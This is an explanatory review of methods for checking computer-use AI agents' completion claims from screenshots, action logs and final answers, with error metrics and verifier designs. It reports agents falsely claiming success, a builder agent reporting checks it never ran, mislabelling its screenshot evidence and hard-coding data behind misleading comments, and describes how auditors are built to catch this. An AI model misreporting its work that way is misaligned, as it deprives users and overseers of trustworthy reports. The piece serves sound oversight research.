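# Verifying AI agents' claimed task completion from screenshots alone

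## What a verifier of finished computer tasks sees and how its mistakes are counted

A computer-use agent, such as OpenAI's Operator or Anthropic's computer use tool, is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. After the user types an instruction, the agent receives a screenshot, chooses a click or some typing, and receives a new screenshot. It repeats this until it signals that the task is finished or runs out of steps. That signal is the completion claim, and nothing in the basic loop checks it. The trajectory is the full record of a run, made up of the screenshots, the actions, and whatever the agent wrote, including its reasoning (the text it produces while deciding what to do, also known as chain-of-thought).

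Completion claims are a poor guide to failure, even from strong agents. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark of desktop work. The agent fully solved 290 of them, and its average score beat the human reference. But it announced success in 64 of its 71 failures and never used its option to declare failure. On the same tasks, fewer than half of a much smaller agent's completion claims were true. Kumar and colleagues found no sign of strategic deception in these results.

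*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) presents a benchmark of 200 tasks, one for each of 200 software applications. Many of the tasks take a person more than 200 steps, but the paper reports that agents "often stop after a few dozen steps", having made mistakes or wrongly declared the work complete. Many other failed runs continued until the step limit, and checking completion claims would not help with those.

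*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents may claim work they have not done because training rewards the appearance of completion without reliably distinguishing it from actual completion. On an easy task, doing the work takes little more effort than reporting it done, but the difference grows when the task is tedious.

### What a run leaves behind

Take an invented example. A user asks an agent to export the open report as a PDF to a folder named Board. The agent opens the export dialog, types a file name, clicks Save and announces that it is done. But the dialog had opened on the Downloads folder, and the agent never changed it. Someone checking the run afterwards could consult five sources:

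| Source | What it would show in the invented run |
|---|---|
| Screenshots | The export dialog with the file name filled in and the folder in small, perhaps cut-off text; then the report again, with the dialog gone. No view of the Board folder, because the agent never opened it |
| Action log | A click on Export, the typed file name, a click on Save, the completion signal. No step that picks a folder |
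| Reasoning | Something like "the folder should already be selected, so I can save now" |
| Final answer | "I have exported the report as a PDF to the Board folder" |
| State of the disk | A new PDF in Downloads and nothing new in Board |

Real agents fail in much the same place. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy et al., 2026) followed eight blind people who used an agent based on GPT-5 for three weeks. Asked to save a Word file as a PDF, the agent found the export option and chose PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. Errors about when to stop, including quitting too early and running on too long, occurred in 17.6% of the attempts it left partly complete. A screenshot would probably have revealed the Word failure, since the dialog should still have been open. The invented run is harder to check because the screen after the click on Save looks the same whichever folder received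 the file.

*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) proves the general point that if the same screen can accompany both success and failure, a verifier that judges from that frame alone and ever approves it must sometimes approve a failure. Earlier frames may help, as the folder name in the dialog might here. Checking the disk can also mislead, because a PDF in the right folder could have been there before the run began.

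*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into "attested" and "asserted". Attested evidence is an observation of the state of the task, such as a screenshot taken after an action, a file read or a database query. The agent's completion message is asserted evidence. In this system, the verifier can use the message to find something worth inspecting, but the message cannot by itself establish that the agent met a requirement.

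### One function, three sets of inputs

A verifier is a separate model or program that decides whether the agent completed the task. Papers also call it a judge, critic, auditor or reward model. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, define it as a function. Write *g* for the goal and

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

for the trajectory, where each *s* is a screenshot and each *a* an action. The verifier *V* maps the pair (*g*, τ) to a verdict, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

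Some verifiers give more than a yes or no. Sun and colleagues let theirs abstain when the evidence is inconclusive. Aggarwal and colleagues score a run against a rubric, a list of separate criteria derived from the task. Each criterion *cᵢ* has a weight *wᵢ*. A vision-language model (one that takes images and text and produces text) judges whether the run met each criterion, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met. Deciding whether a task is finished still requires reducing these verdicts to yes or no.

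Designers disagree about what the verifier should take as input. A screen-only verifier, *V*(*g*, s₀, …, s_T), gets the goal and the screenshots but none of the agent's text. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses one to train agents and gives it every screenshot of the run. The auditor in *Gym-Anything* also gets all the screenshots without the chain-of-thought.

A full-record verifier also receives some or all of the actions, the reasoning and the final answer. Rosset and colleagues compare three verifiers by their inputs. One receives the action history but not the final answer, another receives the final answer but not the action history, and their own Universal Verifier receives both. Results for one full-record verifier therefore may not apply to another.

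A live-state check inspects the computer itself after the run, by running a script or using the interface further. The agent in *StateAct* (2026) must pass one before it may finish. A fresh checker opens the saved deliverable without relying on the agent's narration. Sun and colleagues' verifier also inspects the machine when it has access, but it can consult the trajectory as well.

In the invented run, the screen-only verifier has to read the folder name in the dialog. The full-record verifier sees a log in which no step selects a folder, along with a confident statement that names the right one. The live-state check lists the contents of the Board folder and finds no new file.

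### Counting the mistakes

A verifier can go wrong in two ways. A false approval (in statistics, a false positive) is a failed run that it accepts as a success. A false rejection (a false negative) is a successful run that it marks as a failure. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and 30 succeed. The verifier approves 24 of the successes and 14 of the 70 failures:

| | Verifier approves | Verifier rejects | Total |
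|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Run failed | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Recall is the share of successful runs that the verifier approves, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Precision is the share of approved runs that succeeded, 24 of 38, or 63%. The false approval rate is the share of failed runs that the verifier approves, 14 of 70, or 20%. It is easily confused with the share of approvals that are wrong, which is 14 of 38, or 37%.

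Precision also depends on how good the agent is. If the same verifier, with its 80% recall and 20% false approval rate, judges an agent that succeeds in only 10 runs of 100, it approves 8 successes and 18 failures, and its precision drops to 31%. Sun and colleagues' measurements of a vision-language judge show this pattern. The judge approved 27.9% of the failed runs on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software. It was slightly stricter with failed runs on ScienceBoard, yet its precision was 42.9% there, compared with 68.2% on OSWorld. The published figures imply that about 45% of the OSWorld runs succeeded, against 24% on ScienceBoard, and that difference accounts for nearly all of the gap in precision. Comparing precision across papers that used different agents is therefore risky.

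Plain agreement has a similar weakness. In the worked count the verifier is right about 80 runs in 100, but a program that rejected everything would be right about 70. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would give:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.80, and p_e is the agreement expected if verdicts and true outcomes were unrelated but kept their own success rates. Both would be "success" in 0.30 × 0.38 of cases and both "failure" in 0.70 × 0.62, so p_e is 0.548. Kappa is then 0.252 / 0.452, or about 0.56. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and is 0 for the program that rejects everything.

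The same measures can be applied to the agent's own claims of completion. If each claim in Kumar and colleagues' 361 runs is treated as a verdict, precision is 81% and recall is 92%, but the false approval rate is 90% and kappa is about 0.02. The last two figures are poor because a claim barely changes the chance that a run succeeded, which was 80.3% across all runs and 80.7% across those that ended in a claim of success.

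All of these numbers depend on knowing which runs really succeeded, and the labels that record this are imperfect. Benchmarks mostly rely on hand-written scripts with privileged access to the machine. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had to repair a number of these scripts in one web benchmark before using it to grade verifiers. The problems included text-parsing bugs and checks that did not match the task. Human annotators also disagree with one another. Rosset and colleagues had at least two annotators judge each run in one set, and the kappa between annotators on whether the task had succeeded was only 0.53 to 0.57. A verifier with a kappa of 0.56 may thus be about as good as the labels allow, at least on tasks that ambiguous.

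### What the verdict is for

Verdicts have three main uses, and the two kinds of mistake do not cost the same in each.

One use of a verifier is to score a benchmark. Failures counted as successes and successes counted as failures partly cancel out, but any difference between them skews the reported success rate. In the worked example, the verifier would report a success rate of 38% for an agent whose true rate is 30%.

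Verifiers are also used in training, where approved runs become examples to imitate or earn a reward. With the same counts, 14 of the 38 rewarded runs would be failures. Yang and colleagues found that false approvals did more harm than false rejections when they trained agents this way. They suggest that an agent learns something fairly specific about what to do from a reward but little from a withheld one, so losing a few good examples matters less than rewarding bad ones.

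The verdict can also decide whether an agent may stop. For this use, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion about which error is worse in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*. Their agent reflected on its supposed failure after a rejection and tried the task again. A false approval only meant that it missed another attempt. A false rejection made it redo a task it had already got right, and the second attempt nearly always failed. Pan and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and it may depend on the agent starting over. In what Aggarwal and colleagues call test-time auditing, the agent gets the verifier's objections and continues the same run. Still, the two results together are a good reason not to rank verifiers by a single number, because a strict verifier that suits training could reject too much correct work when it decides whether an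 agent may stop.

### The first designs

Later work most often compares itself with two designs from early 2024, both of which gave the verifier more than the screen. One, from *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), graded the paper's own web agent on 643 tasks across 15 live websites, where most questions had no single fixed answer. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, received the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. On 300 tasks, its verdicts matched human judgement 75.3% of the time with one screenshot (kappa 0.51) and 85.3% with all of them (kappa 0.70). The human annotators agreed with one another at the same kappa, 0.70, before they discussed their differences. This evaluator has done much worse in later measurements on other runs.

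Pan and colleagues instead gave their verifier the instruction, the sequence of actions and, in most experiments, only the final screenshot. Adding earlier screenshots had not helped in their first trials, probably because models at the time handled long inputs badly. One version gave all the inputs to GPT-4V. In another, a small vision-language model described the screenshot and a language model judged from the description. They withheld the user's instruction from the model that wrote the descriptions because, when given the instruction, it tended to describe task-relevant details that were not on the page.

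Their evaluators agreed with the reference labels in 74.4% to 92.9% of cases. On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, the best evaluator reached 82.1%, but the agent under test succeeded on only about 15% of the tasks, so rejecting every run would have scored about 85%, which is why kappa matters. The verdicts were still useful. Letting the agent retry after a rejection raised its success rate by up to 29% in relative terms, and training a phone agent only on the steps the evaluator approved raised its successes from 8 to 14 on 52 iPhone tasks.

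The WebVoyager evaluator's prompt also tells it to trust the screenshot if the final answer contradicts one, but to believe the answer if the screenshots don't show what it describes. In the invented run, the final answer says the PDF is in the Board folder, but no screenshot shows that folder. Under this rule, the evaluator would approve the run unless it managed to read the folder name in the export dialog.

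## The case for judging from screenshots alone

Supporters of judging from screenshots alone argue that an agent's account of its work may be false, and that these accounts vary in form between agents, unlike screenshots. A false final answer cannot affect a screen-only verifier's judgment because the verifier never receives the answer.

### Why leave out the agent's text

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that an agent's claims about its work are unreliable, unlike the actual state of the environment. If a program has crashed, a screenshot shows the crash regardless of what the agent has written. Yang and colleagues make the same point about training, where a vision-language model that reads an agent's responses may reward a failed run because those responses can contain hallucinated successes.

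*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside support for this worry. The study gave 27 vision-language models the last five screenshots of each run, along with the agent's reasoning and actions. Every model's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which the paper attributes to their reliance on the agent's narrative. But the models were less accurate on average without the agent's text, so the study does not settle whether to withhold it.

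An agent's text mixes a record of what it did with an opinion of how well it went, and a verifier that sees only screenshots gets neither. Withholding the text is worthwhile only if the screenshots already show most of what happened and the verifier couldn't disregard the opinion when told to. The first condition fails for some tasks. When a user asks for a fact, the verifier has to check the answer, which may appear only in the agent's final message.

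*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for screenshots that would hold even if agents always told the truth. Agents record their thoughts, tool calls and code in different formats, but every run on a graphical interface produces a sequence of screens. A verifier that needs only those screens can judge an agent whose developer keeps its reasoning hidden. It can also learn from recordings of people, which contain no chain-of-thought.

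However, two agents can do the same job and leave very different amounts of visual evidence, because some agents mix clicking with command-line work. A command that moves a file, for example, may leave almost nothing on the screen. Runs that mix the two account for about 46% of the Ubuntu judgements in a training corpus that Sun, Cheng and colleagues built. They included these runs because they expect this way of working to spread.

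### A strict prompt for a general-purpose model

Yang and colleagues needed a verifier for their training system, ZeroGUI, because nobody had written scripts to check its tasks. GPT-4o generated more than 4,000 Ubuntu tasks from screenshots of random starting states, and training used 725 of them. Yang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, to judge the agent's attempts, without training it for the job.

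The verifier is designed to avoid false approvals, which were found to be more harmful in training than false rejections. It receives every screenshot, because some tasks can only be judged by comparing the screen before and after an action. It receives none of the agent's responses, because including them raised recall but lowered precision. It judges each run four times, with some randomness in its output, and the run earns a reward only if all four verdicts are "success".

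Under the voting rule, if each judgement of a run has probability *q* of being "success", the run earns a reward with probability *q*⁴. A failed run that is judged successful half the time therefore earns a reward only 6% of the time. The rule also rejects some successful runs. One that is judged correctly 90% of the time earns its reward only 66% of the time. Voting filters out random mistakes, but it does little about a failed run whose screenshots are consistently misleading, because the four judgements will mostly agree. At *q* = 0.95, such a run still earns a reward 81% of the time.

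The prompt takes the model through the judgement in a fixed order:

1. Interpret the task and describe what the screenshots should look like if it succeeded.
2. Describe each screenshot in turn, including what the agent did and what changed on the screen.
3. Attend to very small details, since any of them may affect the result.
4. Reason about whether the final state meets every demand of the task.
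5. Give a score of 1 or 0 for the final state. A task that was complete at some point but is no longer complete at the end scores 0.

Putting the description of success first gives the model a standard for judging the screenshots before it looks at the run. Requiring the model to describe every screenshot makes it harder to reach a verdict from a plausible last screen alone.

In the worked example that follows, the task is to back up the emails in a folder called "Bills" in Thunderbird, an email program, to a Google Drive folder called "emails", using only the subject lines as file names. Over eight screenshots, the agent opens the Bills folder, selects both emails, chooses "Save As" and looks around the file dialog. In the last screenshot, the dialog is still open behind a notice about software updates. The sample answer gives a score of 0 because no saving action is visible, which shows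 the verifier that it should treat missing evidence as failure.

The example sets a more lenient standard for success. The emails should be visible in the Google Drive folder, "or at least" there should be a saving action. In the invented run, the click on Save could satisfy the second condition, and the verdict would again depend on whether the model detected the folder name. The prompt also treats the last screenshot as the final state, and *Screenshots Are Not State* shows that this assumption is unsafe.

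Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, tested this verifier with eight newer models on 1,409 agent runs from desktop, phone and web benchmarks. About half of the runs were successful. Accuracy averaged 85.0%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70 on such an even split, and ranged from 82.0% to 87.7%, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring highest. However, asking four times uses many tokens (the units of text and image that a model processes). With one of the smaller models, the verifier used about 71,000 tokens per run, against 17,000 for a rival that asked once.

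Xiong and colleagues also varied the number of screenshots. Showing the models the last ten instead of the last two raised average recall from 70.7% to 84.9% and left precision at 84.9%. The extra screenshots mainly helped the models recognise successes. But the models approved more runs overall, including somewhat more failures, and the averages imply that the false approval rate rose from about 12% to 15%.

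*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Experts agreed with 76.6% of the verifier's judgements of an agent's attempts at 500 tasks. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66.5%. The project chose a different verifier, WebJudge, for its own training. The two tests used different tasks and agents, so the 85% figure is better read as a result on one set of benchmarks than as a general property of the prompt.

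### An auditor that checks evidence

Aggarwal and colleagues developed their screen-only auditor while building a benchmark that needed working copies of 200 applications, each loaded with realistic data. A builder agent running on Claude Opus wrote the installation and setup scripts, started the software, and gathered screenshots and logs to show that everything worked. On its own, the agent often stopped early. It would leave the software on the wrong screen, fill it with placeholder data, or report checks it had never run.

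Their remedy was a second agent that audits the evidence. It compares the screenshots, logs and scripts with a quality checklist and returns a list of problems for the builder to correct, and the cycle repeats for several rounds. The auditor's instructions are to assume that the builder is trying to mislead it, to ignore all code comments and to prefer screenshots to verbal claims. Under these instructions, a missing screenshot of the correct starting state is by far the most severe fault.

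Two cases from this loop complicate the lesson that screens are trustworthy. In an environment for Odoo, a business application, the auditor found mislabelled screenshots that misrepresented how the task began. They were misleading because the builder had selected and labelled its own evidence. In an environment for OpenELIS, which manages laboratory records, an audit by the builder's own model accepted the patient data as realistic. A different model read the script that loaded the data and found that the values were hard-coded, although comments credited the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

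Across ten applications, audits by a different model found an average of 2.1 more issues per environment than audits by the builder's own model, most of them minor or moderate. This is good evidence for using an independent auditor but weaker evidence for relying on screenshots, because a script revealed the problem with the OpenELIS data. The auditor can also launch the software if it needs to, which makes it closer to a live-state check than to a screen-only verifier.

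The auditor that Aggarwal and colleagues use for test-time auditing is much more restricted, since it works from the screenshots of the run. Its feedback modestly raised the pass rate on their hardest tasks. They withhold the chain-of-thought because they found it biases the auditor, but they don't publish a measurement of that bias. This setup avoids one weakness of the original loop, because the system takes a screenshot at every step and the agent cannot pick or label the evidence.

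The two auditors handle untrustworthy text differently. The auditor of environments can read the builder's comments but is told to disbelieve them, while the auditor of agent runs never receives the agent's reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues do not compare the two approaches on the same runs, so their work doesn't show whether a firm enough warning would have worked as well as withholding the reasoning.

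Sending every screenshot also becomes difficult as runs grow longer. On these tasks, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 1,300 steps per run with a limit of 2,000. At 880 tokens per screenshot, the figure for the video model described next, the screenshots from such a run total more than a million tokens.

### Training a model on video of the run

ZeroGUI and the audit agent both prompt a general-purpose model. Song and colleagues instead trained a model to judge task completion. Their Execution Video Reward Model, or ExeVRM, predicts whether the task succeeded using only the user's instruction and a video of the run. The video shows one screenshot per step, taken after each action, at one frame per second. ExeVRM comes in two sizes, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, both based on Qwen3-VL, a family of open vision-language models.

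Their training set, ExeVR-53k, has about 53,000 examples, each made up of an instruction, a video and a verdict:

| Source | Examples | Who performed the runs | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | 23,000 | People, on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu | 50%, after adding synthetic failures |
| ScaleCUA | 7,000 | Agents, with human evaluation | 50%, after adding synthetic failures |
| OSWorld | 23,000 | 30 different agents, with scripts checking the result | 32% |

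AgentNet and ScaleCUA consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because they are meant to teach agents what to do. A verifier trained only on those could learn to approve everything. Song and colleagues therefore created failed examples with a method they call adversarial instruction translation. They showed GPT-5.2 part of a successful run and asked it to write an instruction that would be plausible on the same screens but that the run does not carry out. GPT-5.2 also had to explain the mismatch and name the step where it first becomes evident.

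Suppose a person has correctly exported a report as a PDF to the folder Board. A translated instruction might ask for the same report in Downloads, or as a spreadsheet, so the same video now counts as a failure. The method needs no new video, and it forces the model to compare the instruction with the details on the screen, since the video alone no longer reveals the answer. Song and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, and every pair in an audited subset passed.

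### Removing what does not change

High resolution matters for this task because the verdict may depend on a folder name or a ticked box, but it also takes a lot of computation. At 720p, the resolution Song and colleagues use, each frame takes 880 tokens, and ExeVRM accepts up to 100 frames. Most of those tokens carry little information because wallpaper, toolbars and menus hardly change from step to step. Two pruning rules remove such tokens before they reach the language model.

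Spatial pruning works within a frame. The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and describes each patch *p* by a list of numbers. The rule links two neighbouring patches if

‖p − p′‖ < 0.3,

that is, if the distance between their descriptions is below a threshold. Linked patches form regions, and the rule deletes every region of more than 40 patches. A blank desktop background might form one region of 300 patches and vanish, while the five patches of a folder label differ from their surroundings and survive. By this formula a higher threshold prunes more, although the paper's explanation of the setting has it the other way round.

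Temporal pruning works on one position in the image across successive frames. It keeps the token from the first frame as a reference. It drops each later token *v* whose cosine similarity to the reference, a measure that is 1 when two descriptions point in the same direction, exceeds 0.9999. When a token differs by more than that, the rule keeps it and makes it the new reference. Here is how the rule might treat the file name field in the invented run, with made-up similarities:

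| Frame | What is at that position | Similarity to reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty file name field | – | Kept as first reference |
| 2 | Empty file name field | 1.0000 | Dropped |
| 3 | Field with the name typed in | 0.9700 | Kept, new reference |
| 4 | Field with the name typed in | 0.99995 | Dropped |
| 5 | The report, with the dialog gone | 0.6000 | Kept, new reference |

Comparing each token with the last one kept, rather than with the previous frame, prevents a series of tiny changes from being missed one at a time. ExeVRM receives a token only if both rules keep it.

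Temporal pruning was the safer of the two. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it reached 80.3% accuracy and 79.3% recall on its own, while spatial pruning alone reached 77.6% and 72.6%. Using both gave 80.1% accuracy and 82.5% recall. Song and colleagues suspect that spatial pruning sometimes deletes faint but decisive details. It could also delete blank areas that matter, such as the white space in an empty folder's window, which is evidence that no file arrived.

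Combining the rules mainly saves memory. Training on 50 frames took about 68 gigabytes with temporal pruning alone, 56 with spatial pruning alone and just under 50 with both. Without pruning, full-resolution videos would not fit on Song and colleagues' graphics processors, which had 80 gigabytes each.

### How well the video model performs

On their test set of 789 examples, about half of them successes, Song and colleagues report the following results:

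| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExeVRM, 8 billion parameters | 84.7% | 82.9% | 87.7% |
| ExeVRM, 4 billion parameters | 80.1% | 79.2% | 82.5% |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 80.3% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | 74.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 82.7% | 66.5% |

A small open model beat much larger commercial ones, but nearly all of its lead over GPT-5.2 comes from recognising more successes. The published figures imply that the larger ExeVRM approved about 18% of the failures, and GPT-5.2 between 14% and 17%. The advantage is therefore smaller than the accuracy figures suggest for training agents, where false approvals matter most. The advantage would matter more when the verifier decides whether an agent may stop, since GPT-5.2 would have rejected a third of the successful runs.

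Performance depends partly on resolution, but more on training. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 81.5% accuracy and 80.5% recall when trained at 360p, compared with 84.7% and 87.7% at 720p with pruning. The original Qwen3-VL model of the same size scored 67.7% on the test, so training added about 14 points of accuracy even at the lower resolution.

This makes it hard to fully accept another of the paper's conclusions, that many frames work better than a few. Song and colleagues compared ExeVRM with four older methods, which ran on Qwen3-VL models without special training. On Ubuntu tasks recorded by people, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 55.0% with the last screenshot and a list of actions, and 58.5% with the first and last screenshots and a more detailed history. Two methods that used every frame, including ZeroGUI's prompt, had to run at 360p to fit in memory and scored 48.5%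 and 50.0%. ExeVRM scored 84.0%, but it combined many frames with high resolution and special training.

The comparison is also flawed because the two groups of results cannot come from the same mix of examples. The share of successes in a test set can be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall. For the Mac and Windows tasks, the published figures imply about 76% successes for the older methods and 50% for ExeVRM. A better clue is that the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.0% on the human-recorded Ubuntu tasks when it received the video at full resolution, about ten points above the score with two screenshots. This suggests that dense video helps if the frames are sharp enough, though far less than the comparison with ExeVRM implies.

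ExeVRM can also indicate where a run first went wrong. Song and colleagues marked the time range of the first error in 200 examples and measured how well each model's answer overlapped with it:

tIoU = length of the overlap / length of the two ranges combined

If the error lies between seconds 6 and 10 and the model answers 4 to 8, the ranges share two seconds and together cover six, so the score is 0.33. An answer that covers the whole video scores poorly because the combined range is long. ExeVRM scored higher than every model it was compared with. A verifier that locates the error is more useful to a developer than one that only rejects the run. It also needs only one pass over the run, whereas methods that grade each step need a separate judgement for each.

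### Synthetic failures and real ones

Each synthetic failure in ExeVR-53k shows the wrong task done competently. Real failures are often different. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes the failures in its set of 321 desktop runs as incorrect executions, partial completions, missing files or other outputs, wrong preference values, and results that look plausible on screen but do not match the state of the machine.

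Instruction translation can imitate some of these failures. If the new instruction asks for one more step than the person performed, the example looks like a partial completion. If it changes a number, the example looks like a wrong value. This is useful because accepting incomplete tasks accounted for two-thirds of the judging errors that Sun, Cheng and colleagues counted.

This method cannot produce some kinds of failure. In a successful demonstration the clicks mostly take effect and the files are saved, so changing the instruction cannot create a click that silently did nothing. The method also cannot produce a result that looks right but is wrong, because GPT-5.2 has to name a step where the mismatch becomes evident. The pattern of steps differs too. Aggarwal and colleagues found that 78% of the steps in failed runs of Gemini 3 Flash were retries of actions that had not worked, compared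 with 39% in successful runs. The human audit confirms that the synthetic examples are labeled correctly, but this does not show that they resemble an agent's failures.

The OSWorld part of the training set contains roughly 16,000 real failures, about as many as the synthetic ones, but they all come from just 361 tasks. They may also have taught ExeVRM a misleading association between clumsiness and failure, since agents tend to be clumsier than people and two-thirds of their runs in the training set failed. Song and colleagues report that the model sometimes mistakes trial and error for failure on long agent runs, such as when an agent clicks several neighbouring spreadsheet cells before finding the right one.

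The test results differ along the same line. Only one of the four test categories takes its failures from agents' own attempts at OSWorld tasks:

| Test category | Main source of failed examples | ExeVRM (8 billion) | GPT-5.2 | Seed-2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, agents | Real failures | 82.5% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Ubuntu, people | Translated instructions | 84.0% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| Mac and Windows | Translated instructions | 89.0% | 74.5% | 81.0% |
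| Android | Translated instructions | 83.5% | 74.5% | 78.0% |

On real agent runs, ExeVRM ties with GPT-5.2 and trails Seed-2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84.6%, although the paper's text describes it as ahead in every category. The gap to Seed-2.0 Pro is about five runs, and the category covers only ten tasks, so these results don't establish that ExeVRM is worse. But it leads clearly only where the failures are synthetic.

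The way the test set was built may explain some of that lead. Song and colleagues held out part of ExeVR-53k for testing, with 200 task-run pairs for each of the three categories with synthetic failures. The test examples therefore come from the same collections as the training examples, and GPT-5.2 wrote the false instructions in both. ExeVRM had thousands of training examples from which to learn what such instructions look like, while the commercial models had none. In principle, it could gain accuracy just by recognising GPT-5.2's phrasing. Testing it on the instructions without the video would reveal this, but the published ablations vary only the resolution, the frames and the pruning.

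For the agent category, Song and colleagues sampled ten OSWorld tasks and collected 200 different solutions. They describe the test set as held out but do not say whether they removed all other runs of those ten tasks from the training data. If some remained, ExeVRM could have learned what success looks like on those tasks, and 82.5% would overstate its accuracy on new ones.

More data could help, depending on the kind. *CUA-Suite* (2026) offers about 10,000 video recordings of experts working in 87 professional applications, with notes on each step, and proposes them as training material for models like ExeVRM. The recordings would add successes and material for making more synthetic failures, but no real failures. The corpus from Sun, Cheng and colleagues, with nearly 100,000 judgements, contains many failed agent runs, but its labels come from vision-language models that had read the agents'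 text. Where those models agreed in accepting a false claim of success, a screen-only verifier trained on their labels would learn the same mistake without reading the claim.

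## The case for also showing the verifier the agent's actions, answer and reasoning

A verifier that never reads the agent's account of its work cannot be misled by it, but also cannot catch false statements in it. Those who favor including the account agree that agents often misreport what they did, but argue that a misreport is itself a failure, sometimes the only one in the run, and that the way to find it is to compare the account with the screenshots. They would also give the verifier the list of actions, because a screenshot doesn't show what caused the screen to look as it did.

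### Tasks that end in an answer

A user who asks for the cheapest flight wants an answer, and the pages the agent visits are only the source for it. Rosset and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to look up an image-captioning model and report its notable performance comparisons. The agent opened the abstract of the right paper, which gives an improvement of 2.8% on CIDEr, a standard score for image captions, but told the user that the improvement was 6.2%. Nothing in the screenshots is wrong, and another agent could visit the same pages, report 2.8% and leave identical screenshots. A verifier that sees only the screenshots must therefore give both runs the same verdict, however accurately it reads them.

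An agent can also find the answer and fail to report it. In one run from Rosset and colleagues, the agent reached the right page on the New York transit authority's website and extracted the names of its Brooklyn neighbourhood maps, but left the list out of its final message. One human labeller at first gave the agent credit.

These cases are decisive for tasks of this kind, but they justify showing the verifier only the final answer, not the full record. When a task asks for an answer, Sun and colleagues' system gives that answer to the verifier to test, much as it would a saved file, but it treats a statement that the task is complete as only a claim. In a message such as "The cheapest flight costs $212, so I have finished", the price is the deliverable and "I have finished" is a claim. A mostly screen-only design could adopt the same rule and still withhold the actions and the reasoning.

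### What the action log adds

Suppose the task is to create a folder, and the last screenshot shows a folder with the right name. The action log can reveal whether the agent created the folder or found it there. It also records clicks whose effects are too small or too brief to notice in a screenshot. But the log only records what the agent tried to do, so a click on Save appears in it whether or not the program saved anything.

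WebJudge, a 2025 verifier for web agents, uses the actions but leaves out the final answer, which its designers distrusted for the same reason supporters of screen-only verifiers do. According to Rosset and colleagues, WebJudge extracts the task's key points, scores each screenshot for relevance, and judges the run from the most relevant screenshots and the full action history. In its designers' own evaluation, it agreed with people 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager evaluator. But WebJudge could not have caught the 6.2% error, because it never receives the sentence that contains the error.

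WebJudge did less well on phone tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 phone runs with human labels and built a deliberately simple judge that reads the list of actions alongside up to 48 sampled screenshots. WebJudge scored 3.1 points lower than the simple judge and used 20 times as many tokens. The simple judge reached 90.9% accuracy with its best model, and none of the five purpose-built methods was significantly more accurate than it with any of the five models tested.

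The same study suggests that a verifier can work largely from text. One of the purpose-built methods reads the actions and a text listing of the elements on the screen, and looks at screenshots only when that listing is missing. Its accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 88.2%, depending on the model. However, the listing comes from the phone's software, so this result doesn't show whether a verifier can trust the agent. Wang and colleagues also found that adding the agent's reasoning gained at most a few points, but they published no version of their judge without the actions, so the value of the action log remains unmeasured.

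Text is least useful when the verifier has few screenshots to check it against. One such design is the Simplified Judge, whose prompt Song and colleagues reproduce. It gives the verifier the action and reasoning for every step but only the last screenshot, so the verifier would usually miss a false statement about the third step of a 20-step run. The argument for the full record therefore depends on having screenshots from throughout the run and a procedure that makes the verifier use them.

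### How the Universal Verifier checks the record

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, from April 2026, is the most developed procedure of this kind and judges web tasks using the screenshots, the action history and the final answer. The paper does not list reasoning as a separate input, but the verifier seems to receive some of the agent's commentary, because one of its error categories is a stated intention that differs from the action in the same message.

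A model first writes a rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run. In earlier versions, one call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Early rubrics also included requirements that the user had never requested. One rubric, for a task about finding a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, required ticket details and links. The run scored 5 points out of 9 and failed, but under a corrected rubric it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

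Two further rules keep the scoring fair. Some criteria apply only under a condition, such as reporting the price of a window seat if the requested flight exists. An agent also should not lose points twice for the same mistake. One agent, asked for the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name, chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not for the next step, because it looked up Timberlake correctly. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's total gain in agreement with people to rubric design.

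Next, a model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. This produces a matrix with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion, from which the verifier takes the *k* highest scores in each column. Here is how that might look for the invented PDF export, with made-up scores and *k* = 2:

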